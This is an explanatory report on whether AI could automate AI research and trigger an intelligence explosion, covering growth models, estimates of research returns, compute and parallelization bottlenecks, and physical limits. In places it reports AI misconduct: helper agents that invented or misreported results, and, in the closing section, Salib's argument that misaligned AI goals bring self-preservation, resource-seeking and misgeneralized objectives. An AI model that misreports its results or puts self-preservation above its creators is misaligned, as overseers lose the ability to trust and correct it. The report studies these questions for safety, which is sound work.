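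OpenAI's success rates are more informative. For each task that researchers had given an agent, an AI classifier estimated how long it would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which could inflate the rates if vague tasks fail more often. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

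Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, used the same company's chart to give a much less impressive account of agents' abilities in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay published that September. He focused on tasks that agents finished without help. They did so only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that their success rate was 80% at a task length of roughly 15 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to achieve that rate at about four hours, or 16 times as long.

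Newer figures from November did little to change his view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam put the length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which had published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. OpenAI had also changed its method since September, so the difference between 15 and 16 minutes is almost useless for measuring progress.

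Naam's reading and OpenAI's claim can both be right. An agent may complete a three-day task with a person correcting it along the way, but be reliable on its own for only 15 minutes. Part of the gap between benchmarks and daily work may come from how people estimate task length. Naam notes that METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. He doubts that this explains the whole gap, because his November estimates put it at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, published in August, lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI.

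### The work that still needs judgement

Coding, running experiments and tuning settings no longer look like the main obstacles. Clark reports that the best score on the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code, rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Agents still make mistakes at this work, but they can usually see when a program crashes or a score falls.

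It is less clear whether the agents can choose research questions. People chose the problem in every experiment described here, so none tested this ability directly. Once they had a question, the agents proposed sensible hypotheses, but they were weaker at deciding which idea deserved a larger test and when to give up on a whole approach. People at OpenAI still make those decisions.

Agents can recognise some wrong results. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helper agents invented or misreported results, and the agent in charge caught all five. Apart from one lenient outside tool, their automated reviewers also never accepted either of the two weak papers. But neither paper was good, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. If automated reviewers can tell good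 research from bad, laboratories could use their verdicts as a training signal for open-ended research.

Better error-checking can help a long project far more than it helps any single task. Suppose a project consists of 20 short tasks, each depending on the one before, and an agent gets each right 86% of the time. If it never notices a mistake, it completes the project correctly about 5% of the time. If it notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, it succeeds about 57% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real mistakes are not independent of one another.

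People may also miss some errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines research into making AI systems safe, where many important questions are vague and work on them is hard for people to supervise. A laboratory that finds no solution at least knows it has failed, but if neither the agents nor their supervisors notice a systematic error in the research, the laboratory may wrongly conclude that its next model is safe.

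### Whether routine engineering is enough

Clark's argument that AI could advance the field without much originality applies to research as well as engineering. When researchers repeat an experiment with different settings, programs can choose the settings too, as they did in neural architecture search, an early technique for automatically testing network designs.

Clark was cautious about AI creativity. He cited a group of mathematicians who used a Gemini model on about 700 problems associated with Paul Erdős and obtained 13 solutions, only one of which they considered interesting. He also counted it as a weak sign against AI creativity that the standard example was still the one from ten years earlier, "Move 37", a surprise move by the Go program AlphaGo. OpenAI has since reported an AI-generated proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, so his examples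 now understate what AI can do in mathematics.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research will go the same way. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, from November 2026, quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics current systems excel at. In both, a very persistent worker can make many discoveries that are within reach but nobody has had time to pursue. Chen and colleagues' agents fit this description, since they found good methods by trying far more than a person would.

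The reply is that a machine can check a formal proof in mathematics completely and easily, while much AI research has no such check. Naam therefore expects superhuman results in fields like mathematics, but not equally good judgement elsewhere. Parts of AI research are almost as easy to check, such as whether training code runs faster. But a laboratory may need an expensive training run to learn whether an improvement in a small model also works in a large one, and it may have no agreed test for whether a model has become wiser. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a forum post, goes further, arguing that automated researchers cannot evaluate success on tasks they do not yet understand, so they cannot train a successor to do them well.

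The disagreement is about how much of frontier development is hill-climbing against a usable score. Kirgis and colleagues admit they do not know, and that the skills they tested may not be the ones that limit progress. If most of the work has such a score, AI's weak judgement would slow automated research without stopping it. If the important decisions have no score, progress will be limited by the few researchers who can make those decisions well, even if AI makes engineering easier. So far, people are still involved throughout, according to the laboratories' records. Naam reads Anthropic's published chart as showing that AI led or shared more than 90% of research and development tasks and completed none of them autonomously.

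## A model of fully automated AI research

People still take part throughout frontier AI research, so nobody can observe how fast it would go without them, but a model can show what that speed depends on. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson described such a model in Forethought's 2025 report on automated AI research. They assumed that AI systems do all the work, including choosing the research questions, and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Progress could then speed up or fade. If it sped up, there would be a software intelligence explosion, a period in which better software alone makes AI improve faster and faster.

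The model assumes full automation as its starting point and doesn't predict when it will happen. Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI research will need no humans by the end of 2028 therefore applies to that starting point, not to an explosion.

### More researchers against harder ideas

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose two papers contain enough ideas to double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months. If the one after that needs 18 papers, four researchers take four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of researchers only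 doubles.

Now suppose the second doubling needs only three papers and the third needs four and a half. Two researchers finish the second doubling in six weeks, and four researchers finish the third in about five. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. If the number of papers needed doubled each time, every doubling of efficiency would take two months.

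### The growth law

This reasoning fits a law that economists have used since Charles Jones proposed it in 1995:

g = K × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is software efficiency, g is its growth rate, R is the amount of research under way at a given moment, and K is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is lower, the speedup is smaller because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in Kwa's formula, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, doubling software efficiency halves the growth rate unless the amount of research increases.

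Today R grows mainly because laboratories hire people and buy chips. After full automation, it depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). With the chips fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles that number, so R grows in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R, and folding the fixed chips into K, gives

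g = K × S^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and falls if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes equally long.

The same number, r, describes the returns to software research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Economists can therefore estimate r from past human research, before full automation exists.

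Under this law, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 1, so that β is 1/r. If r is 1.2, β is about 0.83 and each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. If r is 0.7, β is about 1.43 and each doubling takes 35% longer. A lower λ weakens the effect without reversing it. If r is 1.2 and λ is 0.5, each doubling takes only about 6% less time.

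### How far progress would get

To turn these ratios into dates, the model needs a length for the first doubling after full automation. Eth and Davidson use one month in their illustrations. They estimate that the doubling time in early 2025 was around six months, or less if improvements made after pretraining are fully counted, and guess that automation would cut it to a month or two because there would be so many automated researchers. The computing power used to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected this number to rise to many millions within a few years.

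The start could also be much slower. The first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of processing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would do only as much research as a few thousand experts until they became more efficient.

The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first took one month and λ were 1. Ten doublings make software roughly 1,000 times as efficient.

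| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 29% less | 3.3 months |

Even in the cases where progress later slows, it starts fast. At r = 0.7, software would become about 46 times as efficient in the first year, then improve by a further factor of about four in the second. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare the first-year gain with a year of improvement in frontier AI at the time they wrote, which came from more chips and bigger budgets as well as better software. So if the stock of chips were frozen at the moment of full automation, AI might still improve at about that pace for a year or so, starting from systems that could already do all AI research.

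Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an earlier and bolder forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At Epoch AI's estimate of one doubling every eight months, a decade of progress is 15 doublings. If the first doubling took one month, all 15 would take about seven and a half months at r = 1.2, 15 months at r = 1 and roughly 20 years at r = 0.7. The forecast therefore depends on both assumptions, a large initial jump in speed and an r that stays above 1.

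### Why the model's end date is not a forecast

If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month, the time for all later doublings adds up to a finite number:

1 + 0.891 + 0.794 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.891) ≈ 9.2 months

Software efficiency would double infinitely many times in those 9.2 months, and so become infinite. This cannot happen, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. As software approaches that limit, further research achieves less and r falls towards zero. The acceleration ends once r drops below 1, well before efficiency stops improving.

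Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give an example of accelerating growth from human history. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but after 1960 it took only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Extending the pattern would make the population infinite within this century, but growth has slowed.

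Ord adds an objection that would hold even if software had no limit. An AI system has to finish an improvement and put it to use before the improvement can help with the next one. He calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. At r = 1.2, the 20th doubling would take a little over three days, the 40th about eight hours and the 60th less than an hour. But training and testing a new system takes time, and efficiency can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time stops shrinking, progress can remain very fast, but the model no longer describes it.

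The equation may also have the wrong form. Ord considers a case in which growth depends on the logarithm of software efficiency rather than on a power of it. Progress then grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. He thinks this could happen if AI researchers gained slightly from each other's work, though even a little duplicated effort would prevent it. The prediction of infinite progress at a finite date therefore results partly from using a formula that economists find convenient.

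The model is still of some use for the months before the date. At r = 1.2, software would be about 1,000 times as efficient after 6.3 months and a million times as efficient after 8.3 months. Most of that rise could still happen if the physical limit is far above the level of the first automated researchers. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to lie just above human ability. Humans were merely the first species intelligent enough to do science, and they vary widely in talent. Training current AI systems also takes far more computation than a human brain seems to use in growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

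Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because the number of researchers grows while their ability stays the same. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since a laboratory could also make its AI researchers more intelligent. Eth and Davidson try to include such gains by counting any improvement as a doubling of efficiency if it helps research as much as a doubling would, though this is hard to measure.

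### How Eth and Davidson estimate r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If effort grows by 10% a year and efficiency by 14%, r is 1.4. Both rates are hard to observe, and most of the available studies cover narrower fields than frontier AI.

Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch AI's study of image recognition between 2012 and 2022, which measured how much computing power it took to train a program to a given accuracy. Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing programs need, and 3.5 for programs that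 solve logical puzzles.

Eth and Davidson make a rougher estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by around 7% a year. They warn readers to treat this figure with great caution, since most programmers do not invent algorithms.

Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate for frontier AI, because the studies mostly measure efficiency gains and miss others. Improvements made after pretraining could multiply r by up to two, and new capabilities could plausibly do the same again. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. But all the data come from a period when researchers had more chips every year, so some of the progress attributed to people may have come from the chips. To allow for a fixed stock of chips, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2.

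Across this range, under the assumptions in the table, 1,000-fold progress could take anywhere from little over three months to 85 years. The adjustments are also larger than the difference they are meant to settle. Doubling 1.4 twice gives 5.6, while halving it gives 0.7, and nobody has measured any of these multipliers directly. Relying on headcounts is another weakness, because the average researcher may have become better or worse as the field grew.

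Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite a later estimate of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) by Davidson and a co-author. They conclude that the software loop has about a 50% chance of accelerating progress by itself if people do nothing to slow it. They put the chance at about 75% if AI also takes over chip design, and about 90% if it takes over chip production too, because those loops would add to the software loop. They label the work a rough research note, and it is not independent support, because Davidson worked on all three pieces.

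Even if r is above 1 today, it might not stay there. Returns must fall as software nears its limit, so an explosion is more likely if full automation arrives early, while software can still improve a lot.

### Why AI researchers disagree

Researchers who build AI systems are divided about this too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research to be among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

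They disagreed more about what would follow. In 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. A doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a field-changing idea in advance, which makes it difficult to train a system to produce such ideas. This argument is a reason to expect that r will be low or that full automation will not arrive soon.

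Staff at the companies mostly saw a clear path from existing systems to automated research through many small improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts. One participant thought people inside the laboratories were more confident because they had watched earlier objections fail. Others noted that believers tend to join the companies and that companies gain from exaggerating their prospects. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and makes it professionally risky to talk about an intelligence explosion. Both groups have relevant experience, but also reasons to be biased.

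The interviews cannot show how common either view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also predate the models of 2026. The study's definition of an intelligence explosion mentioned both ever-faster improvement and "exponential growth", which are different outcomes in the growth law, so someone who expected steady exponential progress, with r at exactly 1, could have agreed with it.

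The same confusion appears in the public debate. In a research note published in July, METR (2026) found that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any help AI gives to AI research, while others reserve the term for growth faster than exponential or for research without humans. People may therefore disagree about whether it has begun even if they agree on all the facts.

### Whether today's feedback can sustain itself

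In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (15 September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues avoid the term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if laboratories added no more people or chips. They apply a growth law like the one above to present conditions, in which people still do much of the research. Under full automation, doubling software efficiency is assumed to double the amount of research. At present the increase is smaller, and they try to estimate how much smaller.

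The calculation has three parts:

1. **Returns to research.** Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing power devoted to research. This puts r at about 1.
2. **Capability from efficiency.** Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. **Research from capability.** With r at 1, progress can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points at least double the amount of effective research. That works out at roughly 15% more research for every point.

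Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so feedback at Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the company's research at least 15% more productive.

No one has measured this gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

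By this estimate, feedback would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. The gap is probably larger, because employees tend to overestimate their gains and labour is only one input to research. If staff had really become twice as productive, the figure would be about 4% per point.

Feedback below the threshold can still make AI progress a good deal faster. At 9% per point, doubling software efficiency raises the amount of research by almost half. In this model, a 10% improvement from an outside source, such as newly hired staff, eventually leads to another 5.6%, then 3.2%, and so on, until the total levels off at about 23%. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has almost doubled is thus compatible with feedback that would fade if the company stopped adding people and chips.

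### How firm the verdict is

The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the latest figure may be different. If AI had brought no benefit over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain over the last eight, the average would still be 9%, but the latest figure would be about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has probably been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

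They point to signs that feedback is strengthening. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Mythos Preview made a better choice than the human researcher 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The first figure measures how much OpenAI uses its models, not how much they achieve. The second concerns judgement, which people have often called the hardest part of research to automate.

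The estimate of r matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate of threefold annual growth in software efficiency, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth across all stages of training. If the 2026 estimate were right and research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the rough estimate of 9%. But research effort may have grown much faster since laboratories began using coding agents heavily, which would lower r.

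Two of the paper's authors wrote the July note for METR, in which they called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed several ways an acceleration might fizzle out but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Todd reached a similar conclusion to the paper's in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which he wrote before Epoch published an official score for Mythos. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

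Eth and Davidson's model begins only once people are no longer needed for the research, so weak feedback in 2026 does not refute it. While some tasks still need people, making AI better at the others brings limited gains. Once AI can do those last tasks too, the same improvement in software could add much more research. Cunningham and colleagues' result is evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration has not already begun. Their most relevant figure for what would happen after full automation is r itself, and their value of 1 is exactly on the dividing line.

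### A burst that stalls, or progress in only some skills

Full automation could also arrive unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues show how AI might cause a burst of rapid progress that then stalls. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However good that process becomes, training can become at most twice as efficient, just as faster coding could at most double the researcher's pace in the ten-day example. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the second process.

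This is a real possibility because AI helps most with work that a program can check. It might greatly speed up the code that runs on the chips but do little to help find better network designs, which take longer to test. The first gains could look like the start of an explosion, and an analyst who extrapolated from them would overestimate later progress.

AI might also get much better at AI research without improving as much at everything else. The feedback loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms. A system could keep getting faster at programming, mathematics and tuning training methods, while its business judgement or its ability to learn in unfamiliar settings improved slowly. Growth in software efficiency would then pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration, but the wider economy might accelerate much less. The system would also fall short of superintelligence, unless it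 eventually found methods that improved its weaker skills. Cunningham and colleagues think it could find them. For example, a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples.

Laboratories hold much of the information that would narrow these disagreements. The paper recommends that they publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. It also proposes a cheap survey of research managers, who would estimate how much more progress they could make by doubling only their researchers, only their chips, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, millions of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would achieve much less than their number suggests.

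## What a superintelligent researcher would still depend on

The doubts about the judgement of today's agents would not apply to a system that was better than every human researcher at choosing problems, designing experiments and writing code. But that system still could not learn everything by thinking. Its creators would have to run experiments, train the next model and pay for the electricity.

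### Experiments and the chips they run on

Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether new training methods will work, so laboratories use most of their research computing to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product.

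A better researcher would waste fewer experiments. To ask how far thought could replace them, economists use a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) production function. Tom Davidson applied it to AI research in a rough note, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power for experiments, and L is the amount of research labour. All three equal 1 today. Davidson sets α, the weight on computing, to 0.5. ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is 1, labour can always replace computing, and the lower ρ is, the less labour can do so.

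Now give the laboratory a million times as much research labour and leave its experiment computing unchanged. If the two substitute freely, ρ is 1 and the pace becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000,000, or about 500,000 times today's. If they barely substitute, say with ρ at −4, then L^ρ is practically zero and

Y ≈ 0.5^(−1/4) ≈ 1.19

The extra labour makes research only 19% faster, and even unlimited labour would not make it any faster than that. Any negative ρ implies a ceiling, equal to 0.5^(1/ρ) times the original speed.

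Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the real value of ρ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff during those years. If chips can easily replace people, laboratories should have responded by using far more computing per employee, and they did. A 1% fall in the relative price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6% in computing per employee, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.61.

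Whitfill and Wu got the opposite result from the same data when they measured the input as the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run. They took this number to be proportional to the laboratory's research computing divided by its training computing, because an experiment close to the size of frontier models needs more computing as those models grow. The estimated substitution between researchers and experiments then fell to about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

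Neither answer is well supported. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also lacked figures for each laboratory's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of its training computing. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also fits poorly with the later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's total.

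The table shows how much the choice of ρ matters. Pace is given as a multiple of today's.

| ρ | Where the value comes from | Pace with a million times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free substitution | 500,000 | No limit |
| 0.61 | Whitfill and Wu, counting computing power | 320,000 | No limit |
| 0 | The boundary between a ceiling and none | 1,000 | No limit |
| −0.2 | Low end of the range Davidson thinks likely | 24 | 32 |
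| −0.4 | An estimate for US manufacturing | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | Near the low end of estimates for the wider economy | 2 | 2 |
| −4 | Close to Whitfill and Wu, counting near-frontier experiments | 1.19 | 1.19 |

Davidson doubts that figures from the wider economy apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, not a millionfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median estimate was six times. A laboratory with almost unlimited labour could also run smaller experiments, stop unsuccessful experiments early and optimise all its code.

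For these reasons Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of chips matters mainly in the later stages. With a thousand times the labour, the pace is about 10 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if it is 0. With a million times the labour, it is about 24 times today's at −0.2 and 1,000 times at 0. He gave a 10–40% chance that software could improve on fixed hardware, in under a year, by the equivalent of 100,000 times more computing power for training.

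The formula also treats labour and chips as equally scarce today, which may be wrong. A LessWrong commenter on Davidson's note estimated that the computing power available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour had grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If labour is now the scarcer input, adding more of it could speed up research considerably before chips became the limit.

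### Whether small experiments are enough

A fixed stock of chips can run more experiments at a given level of capability as software becomes more efficient. Sceptics reply that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that these need more computing power as the frontier advances. Davidson answers that the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the previous ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

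That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because computing budgets also grew throughout the period. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) suggest in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both bring larger gains in larger training runs, so some of what looks like steady invention may have come from using more chips.

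Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of computing used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A to a million leaves it at 100, because the laboratory cannot use the better algorithms without more chips. But developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips. If the number of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for different methods.

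Chips can matter a great deal even without a hard ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill consider the case where ρ is 0 and computing has a weight of about two thirds, their estimate of its share of research spending. This cuts the effective value of r, the returns to software research, to a third, so an r of 1.2 would become 0.4 and an apparent explosion would fade. They propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group discovers. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still leaves these bottlenecks to future research.

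### Dividing work among a million researchers

Even with plenty of chips, a million researchers might not make progress a million times as fast as one. The growth law for fully automated research accounts for duplicated work but sets no limit on speed, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in a day.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many engineers join the project, they cannot double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they must find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

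His model therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide a project, work on it at the same time and combine the results. Examples would include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the capacity to use it. If a laboratory runs a million AI researchers but can use only 20,000 productively at once, the other 980,000 add nothing until coordination improves.

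The growth law can illustrate how this changes an explosion. Suppose r is 1.2, extra researchers work perfectly in parallel up to the limit, and the number of AI researchers doubles whenever software efficiency doubles.

- If the capacity to use researchers also doubles each time, it never holds progress back. Each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the last.
- If capacity grows by 87% each time and is the scarcer of the two, progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes only about 4.5% less time.
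- If capacity grows by 78%, every doubling takes the same time. Automation may have made progress faster, but it no longer keeps accelerating.

Part of the limit is that a training run includes long chains of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes a technical advance such as faster chips. A laboratory also could not skip the research by trying every possible model, because even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings.

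Research also depends on coordination, where AI researchers have an advantage. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and results. Trammell expects that replacing people with AI could greatly increase the number of researchers who can work together, though he sees this as a one-time jump. But copies of one model also share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied, and a superintelligent system might gain more from better ideas than from adding more researchers.

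Trammell still expects that automation will probably bring a technological explosion, but he thinks forecasts of its timing lack an important measurement. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

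### Training the successor

Some discoveries, such as better scaffolding, can improve an existing model immediately, but others help only after the laboratory has trained a new model. If software efficiency doubled every month and a training run took three months, the finished model would be three doublings behind the laboratory's latest methods.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) addresses this objection and tentatively concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it. More efficient software can also shorten training. Suppose each generation of research makes training four times as efficient. The laboratory could use a factor of two to make a more capable model and the other to halve the training time. Its runs would take three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and the whole series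 would fit into six months.

In practice the runs could not shrink forever, so Ord's point about generation time still applies. The size of the delay also depends on how long the runs are when the explosion starts. The note's theoretical analysis assumes laboratories have already shortened them a lot by then, while its spreadsheet model makes no such assumption and shows longer slowdowns.

### Factories, power and money

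More chips would allow more experiments, and faster chips would shorten training. A superintelligent system might design excellent chips, but a factory would still have to make them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more generally that physical work cannot be sped up without limit, which would slow self-improvement.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a laboratory must wait for more computing at different levels of investment:

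| What the laboratory needs | Investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

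Each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait. The wait matters more because investors prefer to see the returns on one stage before they pay for the next. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's growth at the time would give it a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but that longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

Construction times can be shortened. Elon Musk's xAI completed its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. Epoch AI accepts that robots, better project design or political determination could shorten the wait further, but doubts they would remove the slowdown.

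AI could also help pay for its own expansion, because a better model brings in revenue or investment that buys more chips for the next one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include this loop in a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In that simulation, full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, leads to explosive growth within six years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts an "industrial explosion", in which industrial growth accelerates rapidly.

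If these forecasts are right, a shortage of chips would delay the programme rather than end it, but the delay could last years, whereas progress through software alone might have taken months. Other people could also refuse to cooperate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

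### Whether it would want to build a successor

So far, the system has done whatever research its creator wanted. Many writers on AI risk expect it to be eager to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states this view. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from the same theory of AI risk and reaches the opposite conclusion. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, uses words such as "want" and "fear" only to describe how a goal-seeking system would act. His argument runs as follows:

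1. A highly capable AI system can have almost any goal, including one that conflicts with its creator's.
2. Most goals give it reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, so a more capable system with different goals is a danger to its creator.
3. Alignment, which here means making the new system pursue its creator's goals, is hard.
4. All of this remains true when the creator is an AI. An AI that cannot align its successor therefore has reason not to build one.

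The AI could try to train the successor with the same reward its own developers used. Salib objects that training can produce a goal that merely accompanied the rewarded one. In one experiment, developers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which each needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to collect them all. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting ones it had no use for.

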